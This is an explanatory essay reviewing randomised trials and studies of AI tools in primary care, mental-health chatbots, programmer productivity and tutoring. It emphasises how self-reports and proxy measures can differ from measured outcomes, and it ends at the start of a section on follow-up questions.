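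Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, checked the notes from 5,666 of them. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Of the clinicians with the tool, 36 (63 per cent) answered a survey. All of them said it had improved the care they gave, and 75 per cent said substantially. Those who didn't reply may have been less keen.

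Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose clinician had the AI, 3.8 per cent said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the rest. Chance could easily explain the difference, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff worked on it.

The published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the AI and just under 50 per cent with it. Yet only about 4 per cent of patients who answered the phone still felt unwell. Most of the errors must have made little difference to how people felt a week later. Someone with a cold, for example, could get a pill they don't need and recover anyway.

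The ratings may also exaggerate the improvement in care, because the doctors rating the visits saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only started writing the answers down after getting the tool would seem to have improved. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

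Patients' behaviour was no better a guide to the quality of their treatment. When raters thought the medication was inappropriate, 7.9 per cent of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent when raters thought all the medication was appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who got medicine felt their needs had been met, whether or not they needed it. Measuring success by how few patients sought care elsewhere would therefore have rated inappropriate prescribing above appropriate prescribing.

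Two deaths during the study suggest that the tool could sometimes matter a great deal. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool, which was running silently in the background and had raised several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen levels died after seeing a clinician who did have access. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts didn't always appear on the screen early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. A trial that counts outcomes is needed to find out how often the tool changes what happens to a patient, because individual cases like these can't show that.

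### The larger Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran such a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, and experienced family doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither group knew which clinicians had the AI. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or similar facility, or was harmed by something like a missed diagnosis.

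The table shows the results as odds ratios, adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. A higher ratio is better in the first three rows, and a lower ratio is better in the last two.

| What the trial measured | Who judged it | Odds ratio with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis in the notes was appropriate | Expert panel | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
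| The treatment plan in the notes was appropriate | Expert panel | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| The patient was highly satisfied | Patients, the same day | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | Expert panel, from follow-up reports | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| The patient died or went into hospital | Follow-up reports | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The experts clearly preferred the notes written with AI, but clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the experts were partly grading the AI's own writing. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median of 4 out of 5. But they couldn't see the tool, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so their ratings were unlikely to reflect whether the AI helped or harmed them.

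The raw and adjusted results for treatment failure appear to contradict each other. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinician had the AI and 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0 per cent) whose clinician didn't, so the AI group did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment the odds ratio was 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI.

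Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the AI and only 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw a clinician without the AI and 1,088 saw one with it. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the AI group can have a higher failure rate overall even if the AI helps at both clinics. The patient numbers below are real, but the failure rates are invented.

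| Clinic | Patients without AI | Failure rate | Patients with AI | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 585 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.8% |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 3.0% | 1,088 | 2.4% |
| Both | 986 | 1.8% | 1,178 | 2.3% |

In this example the AI prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the AI. The adjusted analysis allows each clinic its own failure rate, so it mostly compares patients with and without the AI at the same clinic. It also allows each clinician their own rate, so one clinician with many patients and an unusual number of failures can't dominate the result.

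The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but unlike a simple comparison of two percentages, it depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it may seem, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates would tend to agree even if the true effects varied somewhat.

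The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 ranges from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial's planners had hoped to detect a halving of the failure rate. The interval just about rules that out, but not a smaller benefit that would still be worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if they all resembled those in the trial, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year. The AI cost 4 cents per patient to run, or about 8 dollars for each failure prevented. At the other end of the range, 1 more failure per 1,000 would mean 400 more a year.

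The trial also can't show that the tool never causes serious harm. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The main analysis included only 31 deaths and hospital stays, too few to rule out a near doubling of the odds of these events. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

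Large improvements in the notes led to little or no change in what happened to patients, partly because 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure without the AI, which left little to improve. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. In the earlier study the AI prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If it prevents half a treatment failure per 100, then roughly 14 errors have to be avoided to prevent one treatment failure. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of, say, treating high blood pressure.

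The experts considered 92 per cent of the red-alert advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28 per cent of cases. In the first study, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35 to 40 per cent to about 20 per cent after Penda coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The AI's benefit may depend as much on this kind of management as on the quality of its advice.

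### When the public consults the AI directly

Unlike clinicians, most people who ask a chatbot about a pain in their side don't know which symptoms to mention and can't recognise strange advice. Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine*. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* (Ranji, 2026) reviews the trial for a centre at the University of California, San Francisco that works on diagnosis. Members of the public read a description of a common medical problem and decided what to do, such as going to an emergency department or booking an appointment with their doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an AI model or whatever other sources they would normally use.

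When the models received the case directly, they accurately identified the possible conditions and how urgently to seek care. They were much less accurate when people had to describe the problem to them. Some people left out important details or misunderstood the first answer. The models also contributed to the errors by focusing too much on a single term or giving different advice for similar symptoms.

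Exam questions are a poor test of whether a medical chatbot will help its users, because they present only the relevant facts, in order, which users would otherwise have to select themselves. A developer could raise a model's exam score from 90 to 99 per cent without helping a person who never mentions that their headache came on suddenly.

The participants weren't ill, however, so the trial measured decisions about imaginary cases rather than health. Real patients might do better, because they can feel their symptoms and answer questions that a written description doesn't cover, or worse, because they are frightened or don't want to hear that they need to go to hospital. A wrong decision also often does no harm. Someone who stays at home when a doctor would have advised an appointment may recover anyway. To learn whether the AI benefited people, researchers would have to follow people with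 real symptoms and see how they fared.

Ranji also describes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on written cases without human users. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. It did better when the case included measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results. So a model's accuracy on its own also depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose and how much information they include.

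### Personal advice in the United Kingdom

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied what people did with an AI's advice in their own lives. They recruited 2,302 people who were representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent reported two to three weeks later what they had done and how they were.

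| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reported following the AI's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Felt that the advice had made them feel better | No detectable difference | |
| Well-being straight after the chat | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Well-being after two to three weeks | No detectable difference | |

About 75 per cent of the people who had personal conversations said they had followed the AI's advice, a figure that attracted attention because it suggests that a short chat can influence what many people do. Almost 60 per cent of the hobby group said the same, so the difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to what the personal conversations added. The chatbot offered suggestions even when people were only talking about their interests, and it's easier to try a new recipe than to confront a manager. Some people in both groups may also have said yes because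 they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

People seemed as willing to act on weighty advice as on trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the AI's advice. That would be worrying if the advice were bad. The researchers had trained a separate model to catch harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore tested a somewhat safer chatbot than the one the public was using.

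People who followed the advice rated it about 1 point higher on a 5-point scale than people who ignored it, and their well-being improved more. The same was true in the hobby group, where following a suggestion was associated with at least as large an improvement. These results therefore don't show that the advice itself works, although a company could present them that way. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or in a better position to change things, than people who don't.

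Giving the AI background information about the person raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher than with unpersonalised advice. But people who got personalised advice ended up no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

The advice may still have helped. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both conversations helped people equally or neither did. Well-being had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely, but without a no-chat group we can't tell what would have happened otherwise. The main measure also combined ten questionnaires about mood and well-being into one score. If the AI helped someone word a request for a pay rise and she got it, she would have benefited by her own standard, but the score might barely change.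 The participants had also been asked to pick a topic for a study, and many probably had no pressing problem that a 20-minute chat could solve.

### Chatbots for distress

Chatbots built to relieve distress have produced more encouraging results. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested one called *overit* on 254 people in the United States and Britain. In a single conversation of about 20 minutes, it asks about the breakup, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questions the evidence for it, and helps the person consider other explanations. The control group used the same app but only filled in surveys.

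Because assistants tend to agree with people, the designers split the work between two calls to the model. One writes the reply, and the other reads the last few exchanges and checks whether the chatbot has identified and challenged a belief. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

After seven days, scores on a breakup distress questionnaire had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 without it, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the chatbot at 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the version with only surveys. The chatbot did better on both outcome and approval, even though it was designed to disagree with its users.

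By about a month, the difference had shrunk to 2.6 points because the control group had kept recovering, not because the chatbot group had relapsed. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have brought forward an improvement that would have come anyway. That would still be a benefit, since people would have three fewer weeks of misery.

A stricter trial would probably find a smaller effect. A third of the participants didn't complete the seven-day survey. If those missing from the chatbot group improved only as much as the control group did, the benefit would fall from 5.6 points to about 3.6. The app also showed chatbot users their starting distress as a "breakup recovery score", which may have affected how they answered the same questions a week later. And people in the control group knew they hadn't received any help. The breakups had happened nearly 18 months earlier on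 average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first week after a breakup.

The largest recent trial of a therapy chatbot used a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy, as well as a waiting list. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to one of these or a chatbot platform for 12 weeks. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the chatbot group improved by 2.2 points more than either of the others. It also improved more than both on well-being, and more than the waiting list on depression. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups.

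The AI platform outperformed group therapy on anxiety by 2.17 points and the waiting list by 2.15. These differences are almost identical, so group therapy must have done almost nothing for these students' anxiety beyond what waiting did. The trial is therefore good evidence that the platform helped, but weaker evidence that it can replace therapy that works. The platform, Kai.ai, also has a human support team on call at all hours, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, so the students weren't relying on AI alone.

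Students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot improved more. The bond may have helped them improve, as liking a therapist may, or they may have warmed to the chatbot because they were already feeling better. The bond was not randomly assigned, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial of a chatbot called Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among participants with depression, who trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a professional. That figure compares symptoms before and after treatment, so it includes any recovery that would have happened anyway. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the chatbot did better than a waiting-list control group. If the people on the waiting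 list also improved, the benefit from the chatbot was smaller than 51 per cent.

### Better than nothing, or better than another chat?

Testing whether a therapy chatbot's special design matters requires comparing it with a general chatbot, not just with a waiting list. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, with 147 people over three weeks. One group used a chatbot designed around a recognised form of brief therapy, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third used no chatbot. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire, on anxiety or on well-being.

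The therapy chatbot wasn't significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, although a trial this small could have missed a useful difference. In the therapy chatbot group, 39 per cent completed all their sessions, compared with 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group.

Reviews that combine several trials show a similar pattern. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, which covers university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by about 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no help. Two trials compared a chatbot with another conversational program and found no reliable advantage, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations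 in depression but almost none in anxiety.

| Trial or review | Against no chatbot | Against another kind of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Not tested | No lasting difference from a chat about hobbies |
| Menzel and colleagues | Less distress after 7 days, by 0.70 standard deviations | Not tested |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Less anxiety and depression after 12 weeks | Less anxiety than with group therapy |
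| Kuta and colleagues | Less depression on one of two questionnaires | No significant difference from ChatGPT |
| Review of trials in students | Less depression and anxiety | No reliable difference |

Chatbots may do better in the middle column than in the right one for either of two reasons. Talking about a problem, or just having something responsive to talk to, may do most of the good, with the particular method adding little. In that case, ordinary chatbots already provide much of the benefit of specialised ones. Or people who know they've been given help may report feeling better, while those left on a waiting list report feeling worse, in which case part of the benefit isn't real. The trials can't show which explanation is right, because nearly all of these results come from people's own reports.

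People sometimes appreciate a chatbot that doesn't measurably help them. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy in London's public health service. Users found it easy to use and valued having it there, although its conversational limitations put some off. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

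### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot that makes people feel better after each conversation could still leave them worse off if they begin to rely on it instead of on friends. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for this effect in a four-week trial published in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Talking about personal matters left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversation did, but also tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

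The most widely reported finding was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But nobody assigned people to use it more or less, so part of the pattern may come from lonely people turning to a chatbot more often. As in the British trial, no group went without a chatbot.

### How old the tested models were

Most of these trials used systems well behind those available by late 2026. Luettgau and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is two and a half years older than Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model Anthropic released in November 2026. Both Kenyan studies and the loneliness trial also used GPT-4o, as did the ChatGPT group in Kuta and colleagues' trial. The breakup chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, about 14 months before Fable 5.2.

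Newer models know more medicine and reason better, so they would probably give better advice. Whether that would improve people's outcomes depends on what limited the older models. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models could already solve the cases when they had the facts, so a newer model would help mainly if it asked about symptoms the user hadn't thought to mention. In Kenya, the experts approved of nine in ten pieces of red-alert advice, but the clinicians fully followed only two in ten. Clinicians would still have to act on a more accurate model's advice, and most of their patients would still get better on their own.

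Korom and colleagues report that Penda valued quick replies over the extra ability of slower reasoning models, because advice is awkward to act on once the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. The team first ran the checks when a patient moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that this was usually too late.

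## Trials of AI help with work and learning

Nearly all the evidence on chatbots for distress comes from self-reports. Researchers who study work or learning can often time a job or mark a test instead, then compare the result with what people believed. In these trials, people have both overestimated and underestimated how much AI helped them. Some have also done much better with an AI's help but no better, or worse, once they had to work without it.

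### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

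| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

If a job would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought it took 80 with AI, but it actually took 119.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and the measured effect comes from their own records of how long each task took, partly checked against screen recordings. But to judge AI's effect, they also needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which they never observed.

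The recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' knowledge of their projects also left less for AI to add, and that the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required.

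Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, though the evidence for this is mixed. If AI did reduce their effort, it may still have served them, since someone might reasonably prefer two hours of easy work to an hour and forty minutes of hard work. But they could hardly make that choice knowingly while they believed AI was saving them time.

The slowdown was uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to smaller or less familiar projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that repeat trials could plausibly find anything from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more, if effects varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. The tools tested are also long out of date. The more lasting result is that skilled people who had just spent many hours using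 AI were wrong even about whether it had saved them time.

### A follow-up without the keenest users

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with a margin from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

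Some refused to join. Of those who did join, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

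Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI (the numbers are invented). AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20 per cent. If she keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial would measure a saving of only 1 hour out of 14, or 7 per cent. A fair coin toss doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she was willing to submit.

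METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures suggested, but that the trial was very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers had also started running several AI agents at once and doing other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

A developer who turns down paid work to avoid giving up AI provides stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, because she gives up income. But her choice still depends on what she believes AI does for her, and the first trial showed how wrong that belief can be.

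### Speed, value and other people's time

METR has since looked for ways to study AI's effect that don't require anyone to go without it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

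Time saved and benefit can differ because people use AI to do things they would otherwise not have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if the project barely needed one, the time saved greatly overstates the benefit. The same applies to the tenant if the assistant drafts ten letters when one would have done.

METR doubts that the answers are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when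 the first trial was finding a slowdown. Both results could be true, since the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but nobody can now check what the respondents recalled.

A more recent experiment avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the benefit of having AI at all, and one task may not represent research in general. But the result suggests that measurements of AI's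 usefulness can go out of date quickly.

AI that speeds up one person's work may also create more work for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but companies' software output didn't rise by as much. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, left more comments and sent a larger share of it back for changes. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent responding to reviews, but not the reviewers' time. A trial that measures only the user's time, however accurately, could therefore overstate the benefit to a company.

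### Playing well with help and without it

A programmer who will always have AI may care only about how well she works with it, but someone who wants to learn is better tested afterwards, without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) measured performance both with and without AI using Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs and whoever holds more of the 64 at the end wins. Participants, none of whom considered themselves skilled players, took over a game near its end against a computer that played the best available moves.

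In the first game, 111 people could consult an AI coach and 100 played alone. The researchers gave the coach the best move at every turn, and it would tell anyone who asked. Everyone then played two similar games without help.

| | With AI in first game | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average discs in first game | 27.26 | 21.52 |
| Difference in later games, when nobody had AI | +0.25 (−0.58 to +1.09) | |
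| Self-rated success in first game, out of 7 | 3.14 | 2.01 |
| Self-rated success in later games, out of 7 | 2.95 | 2.51 |

The coach clearly helped while it was available, but produced no reliable gain afterwards. The margin of error extends to a gain of about a third of a standard deviation, so the true gain could be as large as those in some classroom trials. The groups may also have differed slightly, since only the AI group had to send at least five messages.

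People in the AI group still rated their performance in the later games higher than the others rated theirs, although their scores were about the same. The ratings were somewhat informative, because within each group people who rated themselves higher tended to have more discs. But a researcher who compared only the average ratings would have concluded that the coach had taught people something.

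Among the 97 people in the AI group who finished all three games, those who scored higher with the coach tended to score lower without it (correlation −0.31). This seems to reflect how they used the coach. People who often asked for the next move did better in the first game and worse in the later ones. People who often explained their own thinking did no better in the first game but better in the later ones, as such people also did in an earlier study with Connect Four. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages averaged 1.78 more discs in the later games than people who had never had the coach.

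One participant opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. This participant won with 33 discs after a 68-second conversation, but averaged 24 in the later games. Another asked about general principles, never asked for a move, and lost the first game badly with 19 discs. This player then averaged 36 without help, tied for the best result in the study, yet described the coach as "not helpful". Li and colleagues chose these cases because they were extreme, but they show that both a participant's rating of the help and their score while using it can be misleading about how much they learned.

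People chose for themselves whether to ask for moves or explain their thinking, so that choice may not have caused their later results. People who enjoy working out a puzzle may both talk about it more and learn it better. The researchers adjusted for self-rated skill and for each person's opening move, but these measures barely predicted later scores even among people without AI. They did show by experiment that wording affects the reply. All four AI models they tested gave more direct answers when they rewrote real messages as direct requests for a move. So an assistant that can teach may still end up playing for users who ask it for moves.

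### Results from classrooms

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the best-known classroom trial in which AI help reduced learning, a 2025 study by Bastani and others. About 1,000 high-school students practised maths either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which everyone took without AI. They may still have learned something from practising, but less than they would have without GPT-4, so the lower scores don't mean that they forgot maths they already knew.

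The kind of help seemed to matter in the same trial. Li and colleagues report that much of the harm disappeared when Bastani's team gave students a version with teaching safeguards, which left more of the thinking to the students. A teacher who saw only the practice scores from the unrestricted version would have thought it was very successful.

Other trials have found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes with and without AI tools designed by their instructors. Most of the tests were supervised exams on paper, so students couldn't use AI to answer them. After adjusting for each class's past performance, students with the AI tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. A gain of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile, while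 a gain of 0.06 would hardly be noticeable.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of similar size among British pupils revising for GCSE science, which they usually take at 16. Pupils with an AI tutor called Medly averaged 13.95 marks in the final test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But 28 per cent of the AI group and 33 per cent of the control group did not take the test. To erase the difference, the roughly 26 extra dropouts in the control group would have had to average about 45 marks each, which is very implausible. The comparison could still be biased if different kinds of pupils dropped out of the two groups.

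Some trials compare an AI tutor with a human one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, studied 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. After help from Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, pupils solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from human tutors alone. Tutors praised the model's questions for making pupils think, and several said they had picked up teaching techniques from it. If those tutors also taught pupils in the comparison group, they may have used the techniques there, which would have led the trial to understate what the AI added.

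*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Its researchers included a group with no tutoring to check whether either kind of tutoring helped. However, they left out sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs. If one kind of tutor bored more students, leaving out those sessions would hide part of that difference.

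In the main experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a test and were still ahead a week later, but they didn't rate their own knowledge any higher than other students. A single study session without AI raised scores by about 1 standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding them gave estimates of the AI's effect between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

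These students made the opposite mistake to the Othello players, who thought they had done better when they hadn't. Like Howard's trainees, they may have begun to judge themselves by a higher standard as they learned more. A survey of what these students thought they knew would have missed the benefit.

| What the AI did | Later result without it |
|---|---|
| Gave unrestricted help during maths practice | 17% worse than students who practised without AI |
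| Coached Othello players and gave moves on request | No reliable difference |
| Helped students during one study session | About 0.25 standard deviations better |
| Supported university courses through tools designed by instructors | 0.32 standard deviations better |
| Tutored pupils for a science exam | 0.33 standard deviations better |

The trials are roughly consistent with the idea that AI helps people learn when it asks questions and harms learning when it gives answers. But they also differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the models and what the control group did, and these differences may explain some of the results. For example, Medly's pupils may have gained partly because they revised more than the others. The trial by Bastani's team is better evidence because it tested two kinds of AI help in the same setting. However, safeguards that stop AI from harming learning don't necessarily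 make it improve learning.

### When a lost skill matters

As a standard for a good outcome, unaided ability suits a pupil better than the tenant, who only wanted her money and can ask the assistant again if she has another dispute. For people who do the same kind of work again and again, the harm from losing a skill depends partly on how often they will have to work alone. Suppose an assistant saves someone 10 minutes on every task she does with it, but because she gets less practice, she takes 20 minutes longer on every task she does without it. If $p$ is the share of tasks she does alone, she breaks even when

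$$10(1 - p) = 20p,$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. Someone who works alone on one task in ten is well ahead. But an average in minutes is the wrong measure if the rare task is an emergency. A nurse who can't calculate a dose when the network goes down may do more harm in that hour than the assistant prevented all year.

People may also need skill in a task to use AI well on it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, which they could do because they knew their projects. A novice with the same tool might have accepted the bad suggestions too. More reliable models reduce this risk for routine work, but someone still has to notice when the AI has misunderstood what they want, and that often requires knowing something about the job.

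One person may gain from a finished task while another loses the practice of doing it. A company may be pleased that a junior programmer finishes twice as many jobs with AI, while she falls behind in developing the judgement she will need to become a senior one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that Liu and others (2026) found in three experiments that people who had used AI for maths or reading tasks later performed worse without it and gave up sooner. Those experiments don't show how long such effects last, and it takes years to learn a profession. To find out, an employer would have to test junior staff without AI from time to time and compare them with others who had practised more on their own.

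Researchers can find out which result matters by asking people before they start whether they want to get something done, learn to do it, or both. The Othello player who typed "where?!" strongly agreed that the coach had matched their intentions. If they only wanted to win that game, the coach served them well, and the two later defeats mattered very little.

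## Measuring outcomes in everyday use and training on them

Trials like these take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Developers can use quicker methods between trials, though each leaves out part of what a good trial measures.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | A message to the user days or weeks later | Her account of what happened | Many people don't reply, and there may be no control group |
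| Signs in later conversations | What users write after acting on advice | Cases where the advice worked or they regretted it | Most people never mention it again |
| Satisfaction prediction | Clicks, reading time and repeat searches | An estimate of the user's rating | The rating may not reflect benefit |
| Simulated user | A profile and a task for an AI to act out | A conversation, a rating and sometimes a finished piece of work | A simulated user has no later life to check |
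| Surrogate outcome | An early measurement, such as whether a tenant sent a letter | A prediction of the later outcome | The AI may change the early measurement but not the later outcome |

### Asking people later

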